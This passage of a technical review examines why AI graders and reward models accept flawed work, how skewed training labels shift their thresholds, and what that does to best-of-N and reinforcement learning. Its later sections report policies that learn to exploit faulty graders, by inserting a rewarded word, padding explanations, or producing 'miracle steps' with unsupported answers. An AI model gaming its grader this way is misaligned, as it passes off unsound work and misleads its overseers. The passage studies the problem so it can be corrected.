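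About 5% of the labels came from an earlier phase, in which people labelled several possible next steps at each point and the solution continued from a good one. In that phase, 85.1% of the solutions ended correctly but only 58.6% of the steps were correct, so the share of correct solutions is a poor guide to the share of correct steps.

The remaining 26.9% of steps in PRM800K include both errors and steps that people marked as neutral, for example because they were valid but unhelpful. *Athena* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts 76% of the steps as good, 12% as neutral and 12% as bad. By that count, good steps outnumber bad ones by more than six to one.

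The share of good examples also depends on how steps after a mistake are labelled. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians labelled all 1,860 steps of 200 solutions to recent competition problems, counting any step that built on an earlier mistake as wrong. Only 58% of the steps were correct under this rule.

Automatic labelling can make the imbalance worse. Some developers label a step by having a model try to finish the solution from there several times, and they count the step as good if any attempt succeeds. But a capable model sometimes notices a mistake and recovers. If it recovers from a bad step 10% of the time, that step has a 57% chance of being labelled good after eight attempts.

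Wang and colleagues reduced such mistakes by having a weak model and a strong one finish each solution and keeping only the labels they agreed on. In a test on 50 questions, this raised the accuracy of the labels from 83.4% with the strong model alone to 94.1%. But the resulting training set was still almost as skewed, with 79% good steps compared with 81% in a set made with the ordinary method.

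### How skew raises a grader's scores

Suppose a grader notices only whether a step adds a percentage back onto a price. It must then give the same q to every step that does so. If a share f of those steps are correct, their average loss is

−f log q − (1 − f) log(1 − q)

The slope of this loss with respect to q is −f/q + (1 − f)/(1 − q), which is zero when q = f. The grader therefore learns the share of such steps in the training set that are correct.

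That share depends partly on how common correct steps are overall. Let π be the share of all training steps that are correct, and let x stand for what the grader notices about a step. Bayes' rule gives

q / (1 − q) = [P(x | correct) / P(x | wrong)] × [π / (1 − π)]

The first factor is the evidence from the step itself, and the second is the training odds. Suppose 10% of correct steps and 20% of wrong ones add a percentage back onto a price. The evidence is then 2 to 1 against such a step. The table shows what the grader would learn from three sets of 10,000 steps:

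| Correct and wrong steps | Correct steps that add a percentage | Wrong steps that add a percentage | Learned q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 and 5,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 0.33 |
| 7,310 and 2,690 | 731 | 538 | 0.58 |
| 8,636 and 1,364 | 864 | 273 | 0.76 |

The second row uses PRM800K's share of correct steps, 73.1%, and the third uses the ratio of 76 good steps to 12 bad ones. With a threshold of 0.5, the grader rejects the step after balanced training but accepts it after either kind of skewed training. After skewed training, it would reject a step only if the evidence against it were stronger than 2.7 to 1 in the second row, or 6.3 to 1 in the third.

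A q of 0.58 is accurate if the grader goes on to check steps from the same mix, because 58% of these steps are correct. Accepting them all then gives the fewest wrong verdicts. The value becomes inaccurate when the mix changes, for instance because the policy moves to harder problems and makes more errors.

### Shifted thresholds and poorly learned boundaries

Taking logarithms turns the formula into a sum. If q = σ(s), then

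s = log[P(x | correct) / P(x | wrong)] + log[π / (1 − π)]

At 73.1%, the last term is 1.0, so the skew adds 1.0 to every step's score. A developer can undo this after training by subtracting 1.0 from every score or by raising the threshold for q from 0.5 to 0.731. In the example, subtracting 1.0 would lower the score from 0.31 to −0.69 and return q to 0.33.

The same amount is added to every score, so the order of the steps does not change. Best-of-N would not change either if the grader ranked each solution by its lowest-scoring step. The added amount also cancels out of the margin in pairwise training.

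Changing the threshold cannot help with an error that the grader never learned to recognise. If the grader gives "the full price is 12 + 2.40" the same score as a valid sum, any threshold that rejects one will also reject the other. A kind of mistake that makes up 1% of errors appears 50 times in the table's balanced set but only about 14 times in the most skewed set, which may be too few for the grader to learn it. The grader then needs more examples of the mistake, or examples that isolate it better.

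One way to separate the two problems is to vary the threshold over its whole range and record both error rates at each setting. If a new training method only moves the threshold, the error rates will lie on the same curve as before. If the grader has learned a better boundary, it will accept fewer bad steps at the same false rejection rate.

The formula describes the best possible fit to the features a grader detects. Real training only approximates this fit, and the imbalance between good and bad examples can also affect which features the grader learns to detect.

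### How current graders err

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, compare several graders on PRMBench, a set of solutions with labelled steps:

| Grader | Good steps accepted | Bad steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.7% |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 50.9% |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 58.2% |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 73.9% |

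The first four are lenient, two of them extremely so. GenPRM-7B is too strict and rejects nearly half of the good steps, so leniency is common among process reward models but not universal.

Pandit and colleagues found more leniency when they tested 29 graders on their competition solutions, which came from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The weaker general models accepted almost every step. Judging by its scores, GPT-4.1 accepted about 98% of correct steps and rejected only about 14% of wrong ones. GPT-5 did much better, with a balanced accuracy of 86.5%, and stronger models have appeared since.

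In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models judge feedback that models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback, a pattern the researchers call "agreeableness bias". The judges' overall accuracy still looked high because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid.

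The researchers also tried rejecting any feedback that at least 4 of the 14 judges rejected. This raised the detection rate from 19.2% under a majority vote to 30.9%, while still accepting 95.5% of valid feedback. The rule still failed to catch most faults because the judges had missed too many of the same ones.

Knowing a judge's error rates makes it possible to correct its totals. If g is the true share of valid feedback, A the judge's acceptance rate for valid feedback and D its detection rate, the share it accepts is

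gA + (1 − g)(1 − D)

Jain and colleagues estimated these quantities from a small amount of human-labelled data. Their estimates of the share of each model's feedback that was valid were off by at most 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the rule based on four rejections. But this correction cannot identify which pieces of feedback are invalid.

### Is training skew the cause?

These comparisons show that the judges were lenient but not why, because none of them varied the balance of good and bad examples in a grader's training data. Many of the lenient judges were general models that were only prompted to grade, not trained to. The 7.5% in Jain and colleagues' study was the share of invalid feedback in the test, not in the judges' training data.

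A grader may also accept a bad step because it looks for an error and fails to find it. Pandit and colleagues found that models that were better at solving hard problems were generally better graders. Raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high also increased the harmonic mean of its success rates on correct and wrong steps from 61.5 to 74.6. The model's training was the same in both cases, so skewed training cannot explain the difference.

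Agrawal and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of skew. They trained Qwen-PRM-7B further on equal numbers of good and bad steps. With the usual pointwise loss, its false acceptance rate fell only from 69.3% to 67.3%. With the pairwise loss on the same steps, it fell to 61.8%. If skew had simply added a constant to the scores, balanced pointwise training should eventually have removed that constant. The further training may have been too short to do so, but the result suggests that balancing the labels alone is not enough.

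### Matched pairs and later steps

Agrawal and colleagues base their training method, PRISM, on the pairwise loss. They prove that false acceptance limits the accuracy of best-of-N however many attempts the grader compares, so they focus on it.

PRISM used PRM800K's labels to pair a better and a worse step that could follow the same earlier steps, which gave about 26,000 pairs. It then added pairs that used later steps from the same solution as hard negatives. In the ticket problem, "0.8p = 12" is a good next step after "the discount leaves 80% of the full price", while "p = 15" would be a bad one because it skips the equation. This raised the total to about 220,000 pairs without any new human labels.

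Such a negative example is relevant and well written, but it may also be true. It teaches the grader that a step comes too early, not that it is false. A grader trained this way could learn to reject valid solutions that take shortcuts.

PRISM also uses a curriculum, in which training starts with easy pairs and moves on to harder ones. The original grader scored each step from 0 to 1, and the researchers sorted the pairs by margin, the difference between the two steps' scores. Training began with margins of 0.5 to 1 and ended with margins of 0.1 to 0.2. The researchers discarded pairs in which the grader scored the worse step higher, because they considered these too hard to learn from reliably. This removes some wrong labels, but also the clearest cases of the fault that PRISM is meant to correct. The final training set had about 132,000 pairs.

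The table shows the results on PRMBench:

| Version of Qwen-PRM-7B | Good steps accepted | Bad steps accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.4% | 69.3% |
| Pointwise loss, with later steps | 94.0% | 67.0% |
| Pairwise loss, 12,000 pairs | 92.4% | 61.1% |
| Pairwise loss, 12,000 pairs, curriculum | 92.8% | 60.6% |
| PRISM | 87.3% | 47.1% |

The curriculum made little difference with 12,000 pairs. The largest fall came when the full set of pairs was combined with the pairwise loss, the later steps and the curriculum. But PRISM also rejected nearly 13% of good steps, while the original grader rejected less than 5%.

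Raising the original grader's threshold might have had much the same effect. If the scores of good and bad steps follow two bell curves of equal width, the acceptance rates put the centres of the curves 1.18 standard deviations apart for the original grader and 1.21 for PRISM. Raising the original grader's threshold until it accepted 87.3% of good steps would then cut its false acceptance rate to about 49%, close to PRISM's 47.1%. But Agrawal and colleagues compared the two graders across many thresholds and found that PRISM had the better trade-off, so this estimate may understate the improvement.

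The improvement also varied by type of error. The overall score on PRMBench rose from 65.5 to 68.0, but most of the gain was in the "simplicity" category, which covers redundant steps and circular reasoning. That score rose from 52.1 to 59.7, while the score for soundness stayed at 71.0. This would make sense if the later steps had mainly taught the grader which steps are necessary and in what order.

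PRMBench is also a favourable test. As Pandit and colleagues point out, its creators had a language model plant errors in correct solutions from PRM800K, the same collection that supplied PRISM's training data. On ProcessBench, where the errors are natural, PRISM found more errors but rejected many more sound solutions. The table gives the scores before and after training:

| Problems | Errors located | Sound solutions accepted | F1 |
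|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school | 71.0 → 73.4 | 96.4 → 93.8 | 81.8 → 82.4 |
| MATH | 67.0 → 72.6 | 91.1 → 82.0 | 77.2 → 77.0 |
| Omni-MATH | 54.8 → 57.8 | 83.4 → 72.6 | 66.1 → 64.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 54.6 → 58.5 | 85.5 → 72.6 | 66.7 → 64.8 |

F1 rose slightly on the easiest problems and fell on the other three sets. So on natural errors, PRISM seems mainly to have made the grader stricter.

PRISM did better at guiding other models. It improved their accuracy by up to 33% in best-of-N and up to 22% in a search that used its scores to choose which partial solutions to continue. These gains suggest that it also ranked some steps better.

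PRISM had mixed results as a training reward. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained on its scores solved 42.5% of grade-school problems, compared with 31.2% for one trained on the original grader's scores. The PRISM-trained policy also did better on MATH-500, with 15.8% accuracy against 14.2%, but worse on OlympiadBench, with 4.0% against 5.0%. Neither policy solved any problem from AIME, a difficult competition.

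### Giving errors more weight

A simpler remedy is to copy the flawed examples so that they appear more often in training. If each bad step counts w times, the training odds become π / [w(1 − π)]. When π is 73.1%, setting w to about 2.7 would balance the two labels. In theory, this has the same effect as correcting the threshold after training, because copies contain no new mistakes.

Wang and colleagues tried this when training Athena, a process reward model for problems that include images. They repeated the solutions that contained bad steps, then used the grader to choose among eight answers to each question in MathVista, a set of 1,000 visual mathematics problems:

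| Copies of flawed solutions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 74.8% |
| 2 | 75.2% |
| 5 | 75.2% |
| 10 | 74.9% |

The best result with copying was only 0.4 points, or about four problems, higher than the result without it. The test could not have detected a simple shift in threshold, because it ranked answers by their lowest-scoring step. The copied solutions also contained good steps, which limited how far copying could change the balance. Cleaner labels helped more in a separate comparison without copying, where accuracy was 73.6% with 5,000 randomly chosen solutions and 74.8% with 5,000 whose labels the two models had agreed on.

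In reinforcement learning, developers can change the reward instead. Suppose a grader earns 1 point for accepting a correct sentence and w points for rejecting an incorrect one. If the sentence has a probability q of being correct, accepting it earns q points on average and rejecting it earns w(1 − q). Accepting is better only when

q > w / (1 + w)

With equal rewards, the threshold is 0.5. With w = 3, it is 0.75.

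Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, tested giving a grader extra rewards for catching errors in answers to questions from a Chinese search engine. Human annotators had judged 86.9% of the sentences in these answers correct. The grader first learned to imitate annotated judgments, then trained by reinforcement learning with one of three rewards.

Rewarding the grader only for its correctness verdict made it worse at finding incorrect sentences and at picking out the least accurate answer to a question. Rewarding it for also judging whether each sentence agreed with its sources improved only its choice of the least accurate answer. It improved at both tasks only when the researchers added a bonus for catching incorrect sentences and a penalty for missing them.

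This is more direct evidence about skew than a comparison between finished graders, because all three versions learned from the same data. The F1 score for incorrect sentences rose during training in the version with the bonus and penalty, and fell in the other two. But the rise was small, from 0.338 before reinforcement learning to 0.345 after, so the grader was still poor at finding incorrect sentences.

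### Skewed examples in a prompt

Labels can also influence a judge without training. Developers often put a few graded examples in a judge's prompt to show what they want. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) tests how the balance of good and bad examples affects the judge's verdicts.

Their judge was Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model that decided whether answers to questions about videos matched the correct answers. It saw four examples at a time. The researchers kept the answers fixed while they changed the examples, and compared the judge with human annotators on 200 answers from each of two collections, NExT-QA and MSVD-QA:

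| Verdicts in the examples | Accepted, NExT-QA | Accepted, MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 accept, 3 reject | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| 2 accept, 2 reject (first set) | 55.5% | 61.5% |
| 2 accept, 2 reject (second set) | 55.0% | 66.0% |
| 3 accept, 1 reject | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human annotators | 56.5% | 63.5% |

When most examples were acceptances, the judge's acceptance rate was 29.5 percentage points above the annotators' on NExT-QA and 19.5 points above on MSVD-QA. It accepted 66 of the 87 NExT-QA answers the annotators rejected, compared with 33 when most examples were rejections. With mostly rejections, its acceptance rate was within 1.5 points of the annotators', but false acceptances and false rejections roughly cancelled out, so the close match does not show that its individual verdicts were reliable.

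The formula for training skew does not explain this result, because multiplying the odds by the balance of the examples would predict a change in both directions. The researchers suggest that the judge already tended to accept answers, and that the examples of rejection only offset this tendency. But with balanced examples, the judge accepted slightly fewer NExT-QA answers than the annotators did. The researchers did not record the judge's probabilities for the two verdicts, which could have tested their explanation.

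The experiment shows that changing only the examples can make a judge much more lenient. It is weaker evidence that the balance of verdicts was responsible, because it tested only one mostly accepting set and one mostly rejecting set. The accepting set also had a different mix of question types, but this probably doesn't explain the leniency, since the judge's results varied little between types. A more extreme set of rejecting examples might still make a judge harsh, and a larger judge might react differently.

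The researchers recommend balancing good and bad examples and averaging results over several sets. Developers tend to choose good answers as illustrations, so they may otherwise accidentally bias the grader towards acceptance.

### Human searchers

People also miss more targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, observers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers have since found the effect in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers, as *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes.

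Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) explain in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that the change is mainly in how much evidence people require before reporting a target, not in how well they can distinguish targets from other objects. This corresponds to a shifted threshold in an AI grader.

Feedback seems to matter. In one study of road hazards, people required more evidence for rare hazards only if they were told after each trial whether they had been right. When hazards are rare, people are mostly told that nothing was there, much as most of a grader's training labels mark a step as good. In some tasks where people sort objects without feedback, the effect reverses and they start to put more objects in the rare category.

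Later researchers have proposed other causes. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes evidence that some observers get into the habit of answering "absent" too quickly. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to lapses of attention. Neither explanation clearly applies to a grader that carries out the same computation for every step.

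The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including having two people search together and making people respond more slowly. The only change that helped people find more of the rare targets was adding short periods in which targets were common and people received feedback, but this also increased false alarms.

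## Is it worse to accept bad work or to reject good work?

A developer can trade false acceptances for false rejections by changing a grader's training mix or its threshold. Which mistake is worse depends on whether the grader is used to choose among answers, filter work for human experts or train a policy.

### Choosing among many answers

Suppose a policy writes N answers to a question, the grader accepts or rejects each one, and the system submits an accepted answer at random. Let p be the share of answers that are correct, a the false acceptance rate and b the false rejection rate. The share of answers that the grader accepts is

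u = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

The chance that it accepts at least one of the N answers is 1 − (1 − u)ᴺ. The chance that an accepted answer is correct is p(1 − b)/u, which is the grader's precision. If the system submits nothing when the grader rejects every answer, its chance of submitting a correct one is

[1 − (1 − u)ᴺ] × p(1 − b)/u

As N grows, the first factor approaches 1, so success can never exceed the precision. With no false rejections, this ceiling is

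p / (p + (1 − p)a)

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) pointed out that more attempts cannot reduce the chance that a wrong answer passes, so no amount of computation can raise accuracy above a fixed limit. Agrawal and colleagues later designed PRISM with this limit in mind.

PRISM lowered its grader's false acceptance rate from 69.3% to 47.1%. If 30% of answers are correct, that would raise the ceiling from 0.38 to 0.48. This is only an illustration, because the two rates are for single steps, while the formula applies to whole answers.

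Agrawal and colleagues also prove that false rejections only slow the approach to the ceiling, but they assume that the grader never accepts a wrong answer. Under that assumption, more attempts make up for false rejections. When p is 0.3, a perfect grader succeeds 99.7% of the time with 16 attempts, and one that rejects half of all correct answers succeeds 99.4% of the time with 32.

When a grader makes both mistakes, the ceiling depends on the ratio a/(1 − b), so false rejections lower it too. PRISM's false rejection rate rose from 4.3% to 12.7%, and including this reduces the gain in the example to a rise from 0.37 to 0.44. False acceptances still matter more when both rates are low, as these ceilings for p = 0.3 show:

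| False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 79% |
| 10% | 20% | 77% |
| 20% | 10% | 66% |

The priority reverses when the system makes only one attempt. When N is 1, the formula reduces to p(1 − b), and false acceptances drop out because the system had no better answer to submit. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example from AI agents that fix software bugs. A single attempt succeeded 32.5% of the time without a grader, but only 25.1% of the time when an attempt had to score at least 0.5 to be submitted, because the grader rejected correct fixes. Iyengar's planning method used no grader for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more.

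This accounting treats a wrong answer as no worse than no answer. If a wrong answer does more harm, extra attempts can make the result worse. Easy questions soon get an accepted answer, so later attempts go mostly to hard questions, where an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was often below 10 once they counted the harm from accepting wrong answers.

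### What the ceiling leaves out

The formula applies to one question at a time, so using an average p for a whole set can be misleading. If half of the questions have a p of 0.6 and the other half are never solved, the average is 0.3. With a false acceptance rate of 47.1% and no false rejections, the formula gives a ceiling of 0.48 for that average, but the true ceiling is 0.38. Real question sets can be similarly uneven. In Iyengar's data, a small Llama model solved the mathematics problems 27% of the time on average, but it almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

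The false acceptance rate also depends on which model wrote the answers. On one set of programming problems, the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from a weak model, Vicuna-7B, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. A stronger model therefore raises p but may raise a as well.

For graders that give scores, resetting the threshold may be enough to correct this. Iyengar compared two Llama models using 19 reward models. With a fixed threshold, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often than the smaller model's under 16 of the 19. When the threshold was set separately for each Llama model, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, this happened under only 9.

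The ceiling also assumes a yes-or-no grader. If the system instead submits the highest-scoring answer, its success with many attempts depends on how often top-scoring answers are correct, which can be more or less often than the average precision. On MATH-500, picking the answer with the highest combined score from a group of graders gave 86% to 93% accuracy, compared with about 81% for accept-or-reject judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it gave about 43%, compared with 46% to 49% for a single judge's verdict.

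Taking a majority vote of several judges raises the ceiling only if it lowers a/(1 − b). Iyengar compared a single verdict with the majority of nine verdicts, each from a judge chosen at random from a pool of eight. On MATH-500, the majority accepted more correct answers (95.5%, up from 93.1%) but also more wrong ones (53.4%, up from 50.7%), and success hardly changed. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so more votes mostly repeated the same mistake. On GPQA, the majority accepted fewer wrong answers and more correct ones, and success with 64 attempts rose by 4.8 points.

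A developer using best-of-N with many attempts should therefore favour training examples, such as convincing wrong answers, that reduce false acceptances, even if the grader then rejects somewhat more correct work.

### Saving experts' time on rare discoveries

When a grader filters work for human experts, its false acceptances waste their time and its false rejections can lose a discovery. Nie and colleagues calculate how many solutions experts must review for each valid one that the grader keeps. If D is the detection rate, the grader passes a share p(1 − b) of all candidates that are valid and a share (1 − p)(1 − D) that are not. The number of reviews per valid solution is

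1 + (1 − p)(1 − D) / [p(1 − b)]

The average number of accepted results that experts must check to find one good one is 1 divided by the grader's precision, so precision determines their workload as well as limiting best-of-N. Best-of-N can replace a rejected answer with another attempt, but a rare discovery may not come up again if the grader rejects it.

Suppose 100 of 2,000 candidate solutions are valid, so p is 0.05. The second and third rows of the table use Nie and colleagues' detection rates on Putnam100 for voting and for OSVerify with its trained validator. The last row is a made-up grader that is much too strict:

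| Grader | Total reviews | Valid solutions kept | Reviews per valid solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 100 | 20 |
| Detects 38.4%, wrongly rejects 5% | 1,265 | 95 | 13.3 |
| Detects 89.6%, wrongly rejects 5% | 293 | 95 | 3.1 |
| Detects 99%, wrongly rejects 50% | 69 | 50 | 1.4 |

The strict grader requires the fewest reviews per valid solution but discards half the discoveries, so Nie and colleagues cap the false rejection rate first.

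Another approach is to put a value on a discovery. Suppose finding a valid solution is worth L reviews. A candidate with probability q of being valid is then worth reviewing when qL is greater than 1. If L is 200, the grader should reject only candidates with less than a 0.5% chance of being valid, whereas a grader that minimised wrong verdicts would reject every candidate below 50%. When nobody can say what a discovery is worth, it is easier to cap false rejections.

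A strict cap on false rejections can require more computation, because one unlucky set of verdicts may be enough to reject a valid solution. On research-level proofs with no false rejections allowed, the untrained version of OSVerify detected 38.7% of the flawed proofs with 10 verdicts per objection and 56.5% with 30.

Nie and colleagues also paired OSVerify with an AI agent that solves mathematics problems. Together they proved three open statements in relative Langlands duality, a theory that links several areas of mathematics, and experts confirmed the proofs. But these successes don't show how many valid attempts the system rejected. False rejections are hard to notice because experts normally see only what the grader accepts. To estimate the rate, they would have to review a sample of rejected work. A grader for open problems needs plenty of sound but unusual solutions in its training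 set.

### Random errors in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, both mistakes distort the reward. If the policy earns 1 point for each accepted answer and 0 for each rejected one, a correct answer earns 1 − b on average and a flawed one earns a. The difference between them is

(1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

With a perfect grader, this difference is 1. Gupta and Joshi explain that random errors multiply the training signal by this difference. Learning is slower when it is between 0 and 1, stops when it is zero and goes in the wrong direction when it is negative. The two mistakes count equally here, so a grader with 30% false acceptances and 10% false rejections has the same difference, 0.6, as one with the rates reversed.

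Experiments suggest that the two mistakes are not exactly equal in harm, but the results differ on which is worse. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, false acceptances did more damage. The factor was 0.3 in both conditions, but the policy scored 14.6 when false acceptances were more common and 16.0 when false rejections were, compared with 20.8 without errors. In another study, of random errors on grade-school mathematics, false rejections did more damage.

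Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested how much random grading error a model can tolerate during training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write short Python programs, which were graded by unit tests. The model wrote 16 programs for each problem, and with a set probability the researchers reversed all the test results for that problem. At rates up to 20%, the model's final score was within 1 percentage point of its score when trained without these errors, and at 30% it was 2 points lower. The researchers caution that the real losses could be larger, since the confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The model's best score fell by 8 points at a rate of 40% and by 30 points at 50%.

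The policy still learns despite these errors because training compares each program with the others for the same problem. Reversing all the results for a problem reverses the direction of the update. If this happens 20% of the time, 80% of updates go the right way and 20% the wrong way, which leaves a net 60% of the original effect. Reversing results for individual programs did more harm: at a rate of just 10%, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864, although this figure is based on only two runs.

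Plesner and colleagues also varied the two error rates separately, but their method could not show which mistake was worse. When the simulated grader failed every correct program for a problem, all 16 programs scored 0, and when it passed every flawed one, they all scored 1. The policy learned nothing from that problem in either case because all 16 scores were the same.

Errors from a real judge can do much more damage. When a language model predicted the test results instead, the policy's best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge but only 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. The smaller judge's rewards kept rising while the policy's true score fell. Both judges recognised more than 90% of passing results, but the smaller one was less precise. The researchers ran each judge only once, and the judges may have differed in other ways, so lower precision may not fully explain the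 gap.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the kind of error matters more than its rate. A random error depends only on whether the answer is correct. When an error is systematic, it depends on some other feature, such as format, which a policy can learn to produce or avoid. The most dangerous errors are false acceptances that a policy can trigger often enough for training to reinforce them.

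Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this with sums of decimal numbers, where they could check every answer exactly. They altered the checker in different ways and tracked the reward and the policy's true accuracy. Random errors mostly delayed learning. So did systematic false rejections, even when the checker rejected every answer in English. In that case, the policy earned almost no reward at first, but it learned to get around the rule and then improved at arithmetic.

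Systematic false acceptances did lasting damage. In two experiments, the checker accepted any answer that contained a particular word. A policy trained with the correct checker reached 85.6% accuracy. With one word, the policy added the word but kept its working mostly correct, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. With the other, the word came with a different style of answer in which the policy stopped doing the arithmetic properly, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

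Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to whether answers with the rewarded feature start out better or worse than average. If the feature is common and goes with worse answers, rewarding it can make performance collapse. If it goes with better answers, accuracy tends to level off. A rare feature that goes with worse answers usually fades, because the policy seldom produces it and gets more reward from correct answers.

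Another experiment showed that the error rate is a poor guide. The checker accepted near misses, which are wrong answers close to the right one. The policy soon earned a reward for almost every answer, so its accuracy stopped improving. The researchers then accepted near misses only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. This lowered the initial false acceptance rate, but the policy ended up less accurate, probably because the reward pushed its answers in one direction.

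### Is it safer to be too strict?

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) compares graders that score too high with graders that score too low. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an AI agent's action. A program could calculate exactly which facts had determined each decision, so the researchers knew the true score of every explanation. Training with the true score raised the model's average from 0.731 to 0.871.

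One of the faulty graders checked whether the cited facts were enough to determine the decision but did not penalise irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its explanations. By the end of training, this grader scored them at 0.940, while their true score had fallen to 0.667.

The researchers found that the damage from a faulty grader was roughly proportional to how often it preferred the worse of two explanations, multiplied by the share of training steps in which it gave the model's attempts different scores. The multiplier was 1.81 for graders that scored too high on average and 0.77 for those that scored too low. If a grader ranks 20% of pairs wrongly and gives different scores in 60% of steps, the expected damage is 0.22 if it scores too high and 0.09 if it scores too low.

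The generous graders were therefore about 2.3 times as harmful for the same amount of misranking. When the researchers repeated the work with different software and models, the ratio was 3.2, but with a confidence interval of 1.0 to 10.5. The padding problem also did much less damage in the repeat, between 0.02 and 0.10 compared with 0.22 originally. The evidence that generous graders do more harm is stronger than the evidence for how much more.

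Arunkumar and colleagues advise developers to err on the side of strictness, but how a grader ranks explanations also matters. A grader missing one of the access rules scored explanations more than 0.3 too low, yet models trained with it did about as well as those trained with the exact score. But a harsh grader that often made random errors left the model worse than before training.

Harsh graders also cause problems. If a grader rejects every correct answer to some kind of question, the policy cannot learn from those questions. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a mathematics checker rejected correct answers for reasons such as formatting. The policy reached 51.8% accuracy with this checker and 54.5% after the researchers corrected the false rejections.

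Not every false acceptance harms the policy, either. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared training on ordinary programming tests with training on stricter ones. The ordinary tests raised the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, and close to half of the programs that passed them but failed the stricter tests were really wrong. But the policy did not learn to produce more such programs, and Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy on new problems was almost unchanged.

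Before using a grader as a reward, a developer should therefore check which flawed answers it accepts and whether the policy could learn to produce more of them. The most useful additions to the grader's training set are hard negatives that the policy itself writes, including new ones that appear during training. Occasional exact checks can also help. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using a perfect checker on one step in ten was mostly enough to stop accuracy from levelling off too early, but preventing a collapse required using it on one step in two.

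## Does a grader also need mediocre and excellent examples?

A grader trained only to separate right answers from wrong ones isn't taught to rank the right ones. In the ticket problem, the guessed 15, the derived 15 and the derived and checked 15 are all labelled "correct". Training on pairs of one right and one wrong answer doesn't help either, because no pair ranks one 15 above another.

That is harmless if any correct answer is acceptable. But in reinforcement learning, once the policy gets a problem right every time, it can learn nothing more about that problem from a right-or-wrong grader, even if half of its attempts are guesses.

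Guesses of this kind do occur. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a 4-billion-parameter model trained on final answers alone. They classified 131 flaws in solutions that reached the right answer. Of these, 21 were what they call miracle steps, where the correct result appears without a valid derivation. When the model had to answer without any working, the right answer was among its 64 most likely answers for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for problems with other flaws. The model had probably memorised some of the answers.

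The researchers then trained the model with a grader that scored its reasoning against a rubric, a list of criteria written for each problem. After this training, the model solved 62.6% of the problems in a 2024 competition with sound reasoning at least once in 1,024 attempts, up from 26.7%. This grader could tell a mediocre solution from a sound one, but ranking sound solutions against each other requires finer distinctions.

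### Why mistakes about the best answers can cost most

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that a grader used as a training reward most needs to be accurate about the best answers. Reinforcement learning often maximises the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Let r be an answer's score, π₀ its probability under the starting policy and β the strength of the penalty. The ideal trained policy then gives the answer a probability proportional to

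π₀ × e^(r/β)

At β = 0.2, training multiplies the probability of an answer that scores 0.95 by a factor about 90 times as large as the factor for an answer that scores 0.05.

The paper's theorem uses this to calculate the true quality of the trained policy's answers. It assumes that the starting policy's answers have true qualities spread evenly between 0 and 1, that the grader's score depends only on true quality, and that the scores are also spread evenly between 0 and 1. It also assumes that training reaches the ideal policy. If g(u) is the true quality of the answers that the grader scores at u, the average quality after training is

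∫₀¹ g(u) e^(u/β) du / [β(e^(1/β) − 1)]

This is an average of g(u) with much more weight on high scores. Here is what it gives for three graders:

| Grader | Average quality, β = 0.2 | Average quality, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks every answer correctly | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Ranks the worst half in reverse | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Ranks the best half in reverse | 0.63 | 0.55 |

The starting policy averages 0.5. A lower β lets training move the policy further, which helps with the first two graders but makes the answers worse with the third.

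However, the weights depend on the grader's scores, not on true quality, so a terrible answer scored at 0.95 gets the same boost as an excellent one with that score. The theorem is therefore also a reason to train graders on hard negatives. It assumes that scores are evenly spread, which rules out ties, the main weakness of a right-or-wrong grader.

The theorem calculates how much harm it would do to confuse excellent answers with good ones. It doesn't prove that reward models that give a single score cannot reliably tell them apart, although the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes it that way.

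### Turning a difference into a criterion

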